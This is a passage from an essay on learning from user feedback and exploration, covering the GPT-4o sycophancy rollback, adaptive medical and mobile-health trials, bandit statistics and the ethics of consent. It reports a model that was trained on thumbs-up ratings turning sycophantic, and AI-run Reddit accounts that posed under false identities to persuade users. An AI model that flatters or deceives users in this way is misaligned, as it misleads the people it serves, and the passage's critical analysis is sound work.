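The update included several changes, one of which was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its early assessment, the changes had looked beneficial individually but may together have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the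 changes were made together, the episode doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The harm came from the update, which had made flattery the model's normal behaviour, not from random exploration. Lowering an exploration rate would therefore have protected nobody. The episode resembles Williams and colleagues' simulations, in which training on ratings made a chatbot tell users what they wanted to hear, but it involved real users and a real product.

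OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the A/B results were favourable. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update trained the model partly to increase user ratings, and OpenAI also used ratings as part of its evidence that the update was an improvement. If people like being flattered, a flattering model does well in both training and testing. Microsoft's chatbot team caught its mistake because it kept tracking a measure that clicks didn't dominate.

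Real users did expose the problem, which partly supports Cursor's argument, but they did so through complaints, while the ratings had been favorable. The complaints came quickly because the flattery was blatant and affected many people. A model that flattered only the most susceptible 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, might not have drawn enough complaints for anyone to notice.

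OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but it wouldn't help if the flattery changed what they want, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob. More control lets users turn flattery down, but also lets those who like it ask for more.

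## Adaptive trials with patients and students

In a clinical or educational trial, a written protocol limits what a learning algorithm may do, an ethics board reviews the plan, and participants normally give consent. The purpose also differs from that of a live product, because researchers want both to treat participants well and to get an answer that other doctors and teachers will believe. An algorithm that quickly moves people to whichever option looks better so far can make that answer harder to get.

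### Eleven babies and one

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung outside the body while the patient's own lungs rest. By the early 1980s, doctors had tried it on 40 newborns over 2 kg who were close to death from respiratory failure, and 28 had survived. A team at the University of Michigan wanted a randomized comparison with conventional treatment, but was reluctant to withhold a potentially lifesaving treatment from half the babies. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, a rule called randomized play-the-winner.

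1. Put one ECMO ball and one conventional ball in an urn.
2. For each eligible baby, draw a ball, give that treatment and return the ball.
3. If the baby survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, add a ball for the other one.
4. When one treatment has gained ten balls, stop drawing and give that treatment to everyone.

The first baby was assigned ECMO and survived. The second had a one-in-three chance of being assigned conventional treatment, was the only baby to receive it, and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the next eight babies were all assigned ECMO and survived. Two more received ECMO after the draws had stopped. All eleven ECMO babies lived to leave hospital, but three died later, two from conditions they were born with and one after having a brain haemorrhage during treatment.

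Such a lopsided result was quite likely from the start. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails, every baby's outcome adds an ECMO ball. The nth baby then has a 1/(n + 1) chance of conventional treatment, and the chance that at most one of ten babies receives it is 36%. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut that chance to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

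The Michigan team nevertheless concluded that the study proved ECMO's benefit. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains why others disagreed. The only baby in the comparison group was the most severely ill in the study. The Michigan team put the death rate under conventional treatment at 80% or more, but hadn't published the records behind that figure. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition had survived on modified conventional ventilation. An exact test that takes the urn into account gives a one-sided p-value of 0.051. If the treatments were equally good, a result at least this favourable to ECMO would occur about 5% of the time.

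Ware and medical colleagues at two Boston hospitals then ran a second trial. They randomized babies evenly until four had died in one group, after which every baby got the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. Of the next 20 babies, all given ECMO, one died. In the hospitals' records from 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 comparable babies had died under conventional treatment, a much higher rate than in the trial. The difference could be due to chance because the groups were so small, but it illustrates the danger of using old records in place of a comparison group.

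In a comment printed with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the Michigan results and earlier experience were already convincing, and that it was unethical to give any more babies conventional treatment. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant*, a 2002 Cochrane review, supports his view that ECMO was the better treatment. It combined four trials and found that ECMO reduced the risk of death by 56%, although, according to the review, two of the trials had unusual designs that made them difficult to interpret.

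The Michigan rule probably spared some babies a worse treatment. But its results left enough doubt that another hospital ran a second randomized trial, in which four babies in the conventional treatment group died. Nobody knows whether a more balanced first trial would have prevented those deaths.

Both teams sought consent only after randomization, and only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues reasoned that standard treatment needed no extra consent, and that distressed parents shouldn't have to weigh options their baby might never get. Ware thought the approach was justified, but acknowledged that withholding information about the study from the other parents raises difficult questions.

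### Prompts to walk and to brush

Recent mobile health trials randomize the same person many times, over decisions with much lower stakes. The HeartSteps app encourages inactive adults to walk. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), its first version ran for 42 days with 37 adults and, five times a day, sent a walking suggestion with a constant probability of 0.30. In the second version, a 90-day trial for people with raised blood pressure, a learning algorithm set the probability.

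*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains why HeartSteps can't explore freely. Too many suggestions can burden people, teach them to ignore the app or make them stop using it. The reward can combine later step counts with people's feelings about exercise and their use of the app. Across four deployments, the participants, technology and content changed, so data from one version may not apply to the next.

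Oralytics applies the same idea to brushing teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe its trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an hour before the patient's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on earlier brushing or a chance to win a gift. It updated once a week using data pooled from all patients.

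The reward was the brushing score, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for sending a prompt. The penalty applied when the patient had recently received many prompts, and the threshold was lower for patients who were already brushing well. It approximated how much a prompt weakens the effect of later ones, which an ordinary bandit would ignore.

The team tested the algorithm on simulated patients before launch. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes the available data, from 32 people over 28 days. The researchers could learn from the data how people brushed their teeth, but none of the 32 had received any messages, so the researchers had to make assumptions about how patients would react to them. A pilot with ten patients followed in spring 2023.

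*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the safeguards. Automatic checks sorted faults by severity. A "red" fault, such as far too many prompts for one patient, triggered an immediate email to the engineers, and staff checked the number of prompts every day. If the algorithm couldn't make a decision, the system sent a prompt with probability 0.5. Each morning the system prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, so that a phone that lost contact could keep using the last schedule it had received.

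These preparations proved useful. The learning service failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 patients, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones used the old schedules. Another time, the algorithm was working correctly, but a different part of the system timed out before receiving its output and sent some patients a blank schedule. Clinical staff found the fault because their dashboard showed prompts for only a small fraction of patients.

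Trella and colleagues also tested whether the effects the algorithm had learned were real. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with patients for whom prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. The comparison supported sending prompts in the evening to patients who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, and not sending them in the morning to engaged patients who already brushed well. In a third situation, the rise in the algorithm's estimate over the weeks was weak evidence that prompts helped, because the simulations without any effect produced much the same pattern.

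The test used data from 72 patients, because a fault had spoiled the records of the other seven. It shows that the algorithm detected some differences, but does not show that it improved patients' dental health. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that every patient received Oralytics, so the trial has no group without it. The data still allow a comparison of brushing after a prompt with brushing after none, but Trella and colleagues leave that to the trial's planned main analysis. In their simulations, pooling patients' data also worked better than learning separately for each patient, but the gain was only about a third of a second of brushing.

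Patients stated their usual brushing times at the start of the trial, and the trial never updated them. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), a later analysis of the data, reports that these times could stop matching patients' actual habits, and that only 56.4% of the time windows contained any brushing. The algorithm could explore whether to send a prompt but not when, so more exploration wouldn't have fixed the mismatch.

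*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* gives a more direct comparison from a larger trial, analysing 7,711 people in four groups. In the first month, average daily steps rose by 676 in the group whose messages a learning algorithm chose, 467 in the group sent random messages, 440 in the group sent fixed ones and 390 in the control group. By the second month, the learning group's lead over the random group had shrunk from 209 steps to 137. The random group did no worse than the control group, so exploration seems to have done little harm in this trial compared with sending nothing.

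A similar comparison for toothbrushing is still to come. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a randomized trial of personalized coaching with 230 adults, planned to start in January 2026 and finish in September 2027.

### A probability floor and a fixed ε

HeartSteps and Oralytics both keep the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1. An algorithm for a physical-activity app in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) shows how such a limit works. It trains many slightly different models and takes the share that favour sending a suggestion, π̂. It then sends one with probability

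π = min{1 − ε₀, max(π̂, ε₀)}.

If ε₀ is 0.1 and sending a suggestion is better under 97% of the models, the app sends one 90% of the time. If it is better under 60% of them, the limit has no effect and the app sends one 60% of the time. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations of Oralytics. *reBandit* (2024) sets them at 0.2 and 0.8 for a trial on reducing cannabis use, so that researchers can analyse the data and evaluate other policies afterwards.

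With two options, ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.2 also gives the leader 90% of assignments and the other option 10%, but it does so as soon as one option is ahead, even by a single lucky result. An algorithm with a floor can keep the leader's share near 50% while the evidence is weak and raise it toward 90% only as the evidence grows. Once the better option is clear, both rules add the same expected regret per decision, so their total regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

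A trial limits that loss because it ends. With a floor of 0.1 on the probability of sending a prompt, a patient who got no benefit from prompts would still receive about 14 over the 140 decisions. The floor also keeps any record from counting more than ten times when researchers reweight the data. In the four-reply chatbot with ε at 0.1, a record of reply B can count 40 times.

As the number of options grows, a fixed floor on each option's probability sends more users to options other than the leader. With four replies and a floor of 0.1 for each, at least 30% of users would get a reply other than the leader. Twenty replies could not each have that floor, because the floors would add up to 200%.

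### Why ordinary tests go wrong

Standard statistical tests assume that earlier results don't influence who gets which treatment. When they do, the recorded averages can be biased. Suppose a teacher tries an explanation that works for half of all students, and tries it a second time only if it worked the first time. The recorded average is 0 half the time, ½ a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The expected average is therefore 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. It is too low because a second trial can correct a lucky first result but never an unlucky one.

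*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in three university courses. (This is not the Williams of the simulated-user experiments.) After students attempted an online homework problem, Thompson sampling chose which supporting message they saw, and they rated its helpfulness from 0 to 10. In one course, 60 students saw a worked solution, six saw a hint and two saw only the answer. By the end, the algorithm was almost certain to show the next student the worked solution. Yet a standard test found no significant difference between the worked solution and the bare answer (p = 0.083), because two ratings give very little information about an option. The algorithm counted each rating ten times, which made it settle on one message faster than usual.

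The researchers then simulated experiments with two messages and 785 students, the number that gives an evenly split experiment about 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists). A false positive is a significant result when there is no difference. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated experiments.

| How students get a message | False positives, both messages work for 50% | Power, messages work for 55% and 45% |
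|---|---|---|
| Even random split | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 6.3% | 39.2% |

ε-greedy has few false positives but misses most real differences. While one message leads, the other reaches only 5% of students, or about 39 of the 785. The ten-point difference is then only about 1.2 times its standard error, compared with 2.8 times under an even split.

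Thompson sampling also exaggerated the difference between the messages. When the true gap was 10 percentage points, the average estimate was 14, mainly because the worse message's rate was estimated at 40% instead of 45%. A high probability of assigning one message is also not reliable evidence that it is better. In a third of the experiments with equally good messages, the algorithm ended up with a probability of at least 0.9 of giving one of them to the next student.

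Williams and colleagues tried several corrections. Weighting each result by the inverse of its propensity removed most of the bias in the averages, but false positives fell only to 11.0%, and power dropped to 35.9%. Their test kept the standard-error formula for unweighted averages, which ignores the noise that the weights add, so this was not a fair trial of weighting in general. They also simulated Thompson sampling with equally effective messages and used the results to set the threshold for significance. This reduced false positives to 4.5% but left only 17.4% power. They conclude that changing the test isn't enough and that researchers also need algorithms that collect better data.

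### Fewer people on the worse option, or a better answer

The argument for adaptive allocation is that it can give more participants the better treatment during the trial. In the simulated courses, an even split gives about 392 students the worse message, and about 39 fewer students succeed than if everyone had received the better one. ε-greedy could reduce that loss to about four students if the better message had the higher estimated success rate throughout. Instructors in the real courses valued the possible benefit to their own students, and it made them more willing to run further experiments.

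A fairer comparison holds precision constant. To match an even split among 785 students, a constant 80:20 split needs about 1,230 students, of whom 245 get the worse message. A 95:5 split needs about 4,130, of whom 207 get it. Most of the reduction in students who get the worse message therefore comes from a moderate imbalance, and going further mainly makes the experiment longer. The extra length matters little if the additional students would have used the same website anyway, but in medicine, a longer trial can mean that patients elsewhere wait longer for the better treatment.

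Ware also warns that any scheme that adjusts probabilities to the results can give biased comparisons if the patients change over time. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but the first 100 patients are sicker and only half survive, while 80% of the next 100 do. If the algorithm splits the first group evenly and then, by chance, gives treatment X to 90% of the second group, X ends with a survival rate of 69% and Y with 55%, entirely because more of X's patients came from the healthier group.

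Researchers can correct this by comparing patients within each period or by weighting with the logged propensities, which gives 65% for both treatments. The correction needs some patients on each treatment in every period, so it works if each treatment has a minimum assignment probability but fails once the algorithm stops assigning one of them. The algorithm must also discount or drop old data to follow real changes in which treatment is best, as with the breakpoints described earlier.

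Ware also raises an ethical objection to the floor. A gradual scheme can spend a long time giving nearly everyone the favoured treatment while occasionally assigning a patient to one that looks inferior. Some statisticians therefore prefer to split patients evenly for as long as randomization is justified, then stop it completely. This argument is strong when a patient may die, but has little force when the patient only gets an unnecessary reminder to brush their teeth.

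### From toothbrushes to chatbots

Operators of dialogue products could copy much of Oralytics' engineering, including the logged probabilities, the daily limits, the prepared fallbacks and the check for whether apparent learning is due to chance. They would need a different fallback, though. Choosing at random whether to send a prompt was a safe default because both options were harmless, but a chatbot that fails during a conversation about a medicine needs to give a safe reply or hand over to a human.

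The results transfer less well to chatbots. Oralytics made one yes/no decision at a time, and a sensor measured the outcome within hours. A chatbot chooses among countless replies, and the only feedback is often whether the user liked the reply. The trials in university courses are more similar to this, since they compared explanations and used students' ratings as the reward. But instructors helped write each message in advance, and a rating of helpfulness doesn't show whether the student learned anything.

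The participants also differ from a chatbot's users. Oralytics patients had enrolled, and staff registered them only after the toothbrush had recorded a successful session. A chatbot's users include people in crisis and people who never agreed to take part in a study. The trials are too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of 72 patients had suffered any, the true rate could still be about 4%, or 40,000 people in a service with a million users.

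## Surveys, disputed experiments and the question of consent

Unlike the patients in the Oralytics trial, users usually don't know when a product is exploring, and nobody has asked for their consent. Two experiments of this kind caused a public outcry, and psychologists have since argued about what people object to.

### Facebook's news feeds and Zurich's Reddit accounts

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread through written posts. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes the method. Software labelled posts as positive or negative by the words they contained. Facebook then randomly hid some positive posts from some users and some negative posts from others. It added nothing to anyone's feed. The researchers counted emotional words in about three million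 posts, including those the affected users later wrote.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words. Among users who saw fewer negative posts, the drop in negative words was slightly smaller. These averages over very large groups can't rule out a stronger reaction in a few people who were already depressed. Word counts are also a rough measure of mood, and early tests of the word-counting software used diaries and other longer texts, not short status updates.

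When the study appeared in June 2014, many journalists and scholars condemned it. The researchers replied that the hidden posts were a very small share of the total, that users could still find them on their friends' pages, that no human had read anyone's posts, and that Facebook filters the feed anyway. At the time, it selected about 300 of an average of 1,500 available items. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that informed consent requires at least a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, a contact person and a way to opt out without penalty, and that Facebook had not effectively provided these. Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the study, later proposed informing users after an experiment, because he thought asking permission for every online experiment was unrealistic. Puschmann and Bozdag conclude that the controversy arose more from the unequal relationship between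 researchers and subjects than from the effects of the research.

The second experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a machine had written them. Some comments were generic. Others were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The accounts' false identities included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

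The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and users were furious. The forum's rules required commenters to disclose AI-written text. A university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. In its draft, the team had reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers took the human rate from ordinary comments on the forum instead of randomly assigning posts to human writers, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

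Facebook hid genuine posts, whereas the Zurich team lied to people about who was talking to them. Posing as a rape survivor would be objectionable even if every user had received the same comment and nobody had measured anything. A chatbot that picks one of four honest openings does not deceive users in this way. But if a language model wrote the openings and was rewarded for persuading people, it could invent a life story without any researcher planning it.

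### Do people object to testing or to what is tested?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that many people dislike a test of two policies even if they would accept either policy for everyone. Their 16 studies had 5,873 participants, who each read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. The average rating was 3.93 for printing it on their badges, 4.35 for hanging it up as a poster, and 2.74 for randomly assigning patients to one or the other.

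Another of the studies covered seven decisions outside ordinary medical care. The first three columns show the percentage of people who called each option inappropriate. The last column is the sum of the first two.

| Decision about | Policy A | Policy B | Test of A against B | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
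| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 39.5 |

The last column matters because of an objection that Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn raise in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). Suppose a host serves half the guests a dessert with dairy and the other half one with peanuts. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% have a reason to object to the experiment, though none of them objects to experiments in general. In the table, opposition to the test never clearly exceeds the sum of the opposition to its two policies, so it could come entirely from people who disliked one of them, if few disliked both.

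Some people dislike both policies, so the sum overstates how much this can explain. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap by asking 99 new people to rate both policies in every scenario. They used the correlation between those ratings, 0.33, to pair up the original answers as if each pair came from one person. The lower rating in each pair averaged 3.44, and the test's rating averaged 3.48. In an earlier paper, the same three researchers asked people directly about low-stakes corporate experiments and found that people rated an experiment no lower than its worst condition.

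Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test side by side. In four of five scenarios, people rated the test lower on average than the policy they liked least. In the hospital checklist scenario, the test averaged 3.33 and the less-liked policy 3.63. The exception was self-driving cars, where the test averaged 3.62 and the less-liked policy 3.31. Across all five, 24% of participants called the test inappropriate without objecting to either policy, but 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

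The side-by-side format may have produced part of this result. In the genetic-testing scenario, the test scored 3.60 in 2019, when people saw it alone, and 3.17 in 2020, when they could compare it with the alternatives. That 0.43 drop is nearly as large as the 0.48 gap between the test and the less-liked policy in 2020. Heck and colleagues point out that outside a survey, people who hear about an experiment rarely learn what else the organization could have done.

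Dietvorst and colleagues also object that the descriptions reveal different things. Only the account of the hospital test makes it obvious that the director has two ways to prevent deadly infections and withholds one from each patient. Similarly, a doctor who tests two blood-pressure drugs admits to not knowing which is better, while a doctor who prescribes one of them to everybody sounds confident. Meyer and colleagues had tried to remove one difference by moving the drug scenario to a walk-in clinic, where patients see whichever doctor is free and so get a more or less random drug anyway. The gap shrank by about 30% in one sample. In another, the gap was much smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

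People seem to object less to an experiment when they doubt that anyone knows what works. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the trial below the option they liked least, and 6% to 35% rated it above the one they liked most. The aversion was weakest, and not statistically significant, for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. One likely reason is that nobody could assume doctors already knew the answer.

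A team from Boston and Aarhus universities challenged the finding as a whole in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023). According to a reply, *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023), the team's exact repetition of an original study reproduced the aversion perfectly, but six modified versions led the team to conclude that the aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas and colleagues object that the modified versions changed many things at once. For example, participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor and answered six questions about each. The aversion appeared on some of those questions but not others.

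These results are compatible if some people dislike one of the options, some learn something unwelcome from the description of the test, and a minority dislikes randomized testing itself. To separate these effects, a study would have to ask the same people about every option, give them the same information about each, and change one feature of the description at a time. None of these studies did all three.

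### What the surveys imply for a chatbot that explores

If people judge an experiment by its worst condition, the operator should worry most about the worst reply on the list. Adding the fifth reply, which satisfies only 10% of users, could lead people to object to the whole system even at a low ε. A long list is also riskier than a short one. If a different 5% of users found each of four replies unacceptable, 20% would have a reason to object to the exploration.

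If some people dislike testing itself, removing bad replies from the list won't satisfy them. About a quarter of chatbot users would object to replies being chosen at random, even if they accepted every reply on the list, if they resemble Heck and colleagues' participants. That estimate is probably too high for a printer helpline, because the participants judged scenarios involving hospitals, pensions and genetic tests, and the study of low-stakes corporate experiments found no such aversion.

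The tests described in the surveys also mostly compared two options and often ended with everyone receiving the better one. By contrast, ε-greedy with a fixed ε keeps giving some people other replies after the best one is known. Meyer and colleagues deliberately left out cases where one option is already known to be inferior, and they note that many ethicists would consider it unethical to assign people to a treatment known to be worse than standard care. Their defence of testing therefore fits the chatbot's first few thousand conversations better than its millionth. An operator who is still exploring by then needs another justification, such as evidence that users' reactions change.

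Social media users care more about knowing of a study than about most of its other features. In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit. About 85% were at least slightly aware that academics use social media data. Respondents generally found four real experiments somewhat acceptable, and liberals rated them 0.37 points higher than conservatives on a scale from −2 to 2. Asked what determined their concern about such research, 38.3% called participants' awareness of the study extremely important, while 21.2% said the same of the kind of data collected and 11.2% of how long collection lasts. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, a letter arguing that the public should help design the rules, Straub writes that nearly 40% of users "most value transparency". The survey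 supports a weaker claim, because respondents rated each factor separately and could call several extremely important.

Telling people about exploration may not satisfy those who object, however. Vogt and colleagues report that, in separate work, substantial shares of people objected to experiments even when the description said participants would be asked for consent.

### When no person chooses each trial

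American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979, which names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *Worse Than Spam* (2017) explains that under these principles people should take part voluntarily and with adequate information, researchers should avoid harm and maximize benefits, and the burdens and benefits of research should be fairly distributed. Bird and colleagues apply the principles to autonomous experimentation. In summary, they say a system should protect users' autonomy, minimize the risk to them and distribute that risk fairly. They also note that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to autonomous systems.

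An ethics board normally reviews a protocol with fixed conditions, a set number of participants and an end date. The chatbot's ε-greedy experiment has no end date, and the operator can add or remove replies at any time. If a language model writes and adds new openings every night, it is possible that no human has read the one a given user receives. The board could still review the system's rules, such as who may add a reply, how high ε may go and which conversations are exempt, but it would be approving the experiment before some of its conditions existed.

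Respect for persons is difficult for the same reason. A customer who has 40 conversations with the chatbot at an ε of 0.1 has a 96% chance of receiving at least one reply other than the leader. Asking for consent before each draw would be impractical, so customers would have to consent in advance to the whole arrangement, including replies that nobody has written yet. Puschmann and Bozdag discuss the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's argument that it may not make sense to ask people to consent to unknown hazards. The alternative is to tell people that an experiment is running and what the known risks are, let them leave at any time, and inform them when it stops. Leaving is technically simple with ε-greedy, since the system can give that user the leading reply every time.

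Beneficence requires someone to weigh a possible harm before it occurs. A bandit algorithm can learn to avoid a harmful reply only after that reply has harmed users, and only if the reward records the harm. A person therefore has to decide beforehand which replies are safe enough to try.

Whether exploration is fair depends on whom it affects. Under ε-greedy, everyone runs the same risk of a random reply, but a confusing answer may delay a fluent customer by a minute and leave someone with poor English without help. Algorithms that explore where their estimates are uncertain, like LinUCB in the example of the two bridges, can also experiment more on groups with little data, even if no one intends it. An operator would notice this only by comparing exploration rates and outcomes between groups, which requires knowing each user's group.

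### The case for exploring without asking

Companies also impose untested decisions on people, and hardly anybody asks for consent to those. Suppose the operator of the four-reply chatbot picks reply B because a manager likes it. Over a million conversations, that leaves 100,000 fewer users satisfied than reply A would. Once A is in the lead, exploration with ε at 0.1 leaves 7,500 fewer satisfied. If only exploration required consent, the operator could avoid asking by choosing reply B for everyone, even though that does more than thirteen times as much damage.

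Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and first author on the 2019 surveys, calls the tendency to see only the test as an experiment the "A/B illusion". Meyer (2015) argues that running a test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing A on everyone on intuition. For example, Pearson Education, which sells teaching software, drew criticism for randomly showing students at different schools one of two kinds of encouraging message or none. The students without encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had made the plausible assumption that encouragement helps, it would have given everyone a worse product, and probably nobody would have complained.

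Survey respondents were inconsistent about consent. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues coded the comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that the people affected had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although the people affected by it had no more choice.

Such tests are common. *Experiments and Consent*, a blog post by jefftk (2019), mentions UPS, which found by experiment that delivery routes with fewer left turns were more efficient, and companies that introduce products in test markets. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom research, describes a teacher who tries something new as running an uncontrolled experiment on the whole class. Google ran 100 to 200 experiments a day in 2011, according to *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study* (Meyer, 2018). If each one required a separate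 consent form, people would mostly learn to click without reading.

jefftk proposes a simple rule. If it is acceptable to do A and acceptable to do B, it is acceptable to test one against the other. Consent is necessary when an experiment would hurt people or violate a duty towards them. The notorious experiments of the past, such as leaving syphilis untreated, were wrong because of what the researchers did to people, whether or not they were collecting data. The rule also condemns the Zurich experiment, since deceiving people with an invented trauma is not acceptable in the first place.

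Asking for consent can also spoil the results. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to choose responses to abuse on a social network. Its developers didn't ask users for consent because people who know they are in a security study may behave differently, and those who agree to join may not resemble the rest. They add that a consent process would have taken a lot of engineering work. These reasons are strong when the users include spammers trying to avoid detection, but weaker for a printer helpline, where customers who know about the exploration will probably still want a working printer. Grimmelmann also rejects the general argument that better data is reason enough to go without consent, because "if it were, informed consent would never be viable".

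For low-stakes conversations, the case against requiring individual consent is convincing. A reply that satisfies 70% of printer owners is an acceptable product even when the company knows of one that satisfies 80%, so jefftk's rule permits an occasional random draw. But this doesn't justify secrecy. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research, notes that even completely benign studies raise concerns about autonomy, and suggests that researchers can seek some form of consent before or after. The company could easily add a one-sentence notice to the chat window and a switch that turns random replies off. If a fifth of users turned them off, the chatbot would still collect four-fifths of its exploratory data, though it would learn less about what suits people who opt out.

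Rules aimed only at experiments would also miss much of the harm that products cause. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, reached users as a normal release rather than a randomized experiment, so a rule requiring consent to experiments would not have covered it.

### Replies about health and self-harm

jefftk's rule depends on someone having judged each option acceptable for the person who receives it. This is easy for printers and much harder for a general chatbot, in which a few conversations are about medicines or suicide. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand mentions self-harm and that the chatbot uses the same four openings everywhere. In a million conversations, 75 people who mention self-harm get a reply other than A. With a gap of 0.1, regret records this as 7.5 fewer satisfied users, the same as for 75 people with printer trouble.

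Suppose reply C is friendly and slightly flippant, and raises the probability of serious harm in conversations about self-harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 235,000 such conversations for each reply. By the end, about 47 people would have come to serious harm after reply C, compared with about 24 after the safer reply. The chatbot would take far longer to detect the difference, because it randomly gives reply C to only 25 of these people per million conversations. Even a reward that gave serious harm its proper weight couldn't solve this, because the learner would have almost no data on such harm.

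Health care already restricts this way of learning. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, explains that outside a trial, a doctor can't prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, just to see whether it works, but may prescribe it for the patient's benefit and then learn from the result. An exploratory draw in ε-greedy is the kind of choice a doctor can't make outside a trial, because the system makes it to gain information and ignores what it already knows about the patient. Weisenthal also argues that training a system to chat well doesn't by itself teach it to treat patients well.

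The usual arguments for low-stakes testing are weaker here too. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says A/B tests of health messages usually carry minimal risk, but advises more care with sensitive topics and methods that people might consider manipulative. For these it recommends platforms where researchers can obtain consent or explain the study afterwards. Both are difficult in a crisis, because someone who has just written about wanting to die is in no position to consider a consent form, and a later explanation may come too late.

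The simplest precaution is to turn off exploration in conversations with people in distress, much as Microsoft's support chatbot did when customers asked for a human, but the system has to recognize those conversations first. If it detects 95% of the 1,000 conversations, 50 remain in the experiment, and about four of those people get a reply other than the leading one. Every reply on the list therefore has to be safe for someone in distress, including replies written for printer problems.

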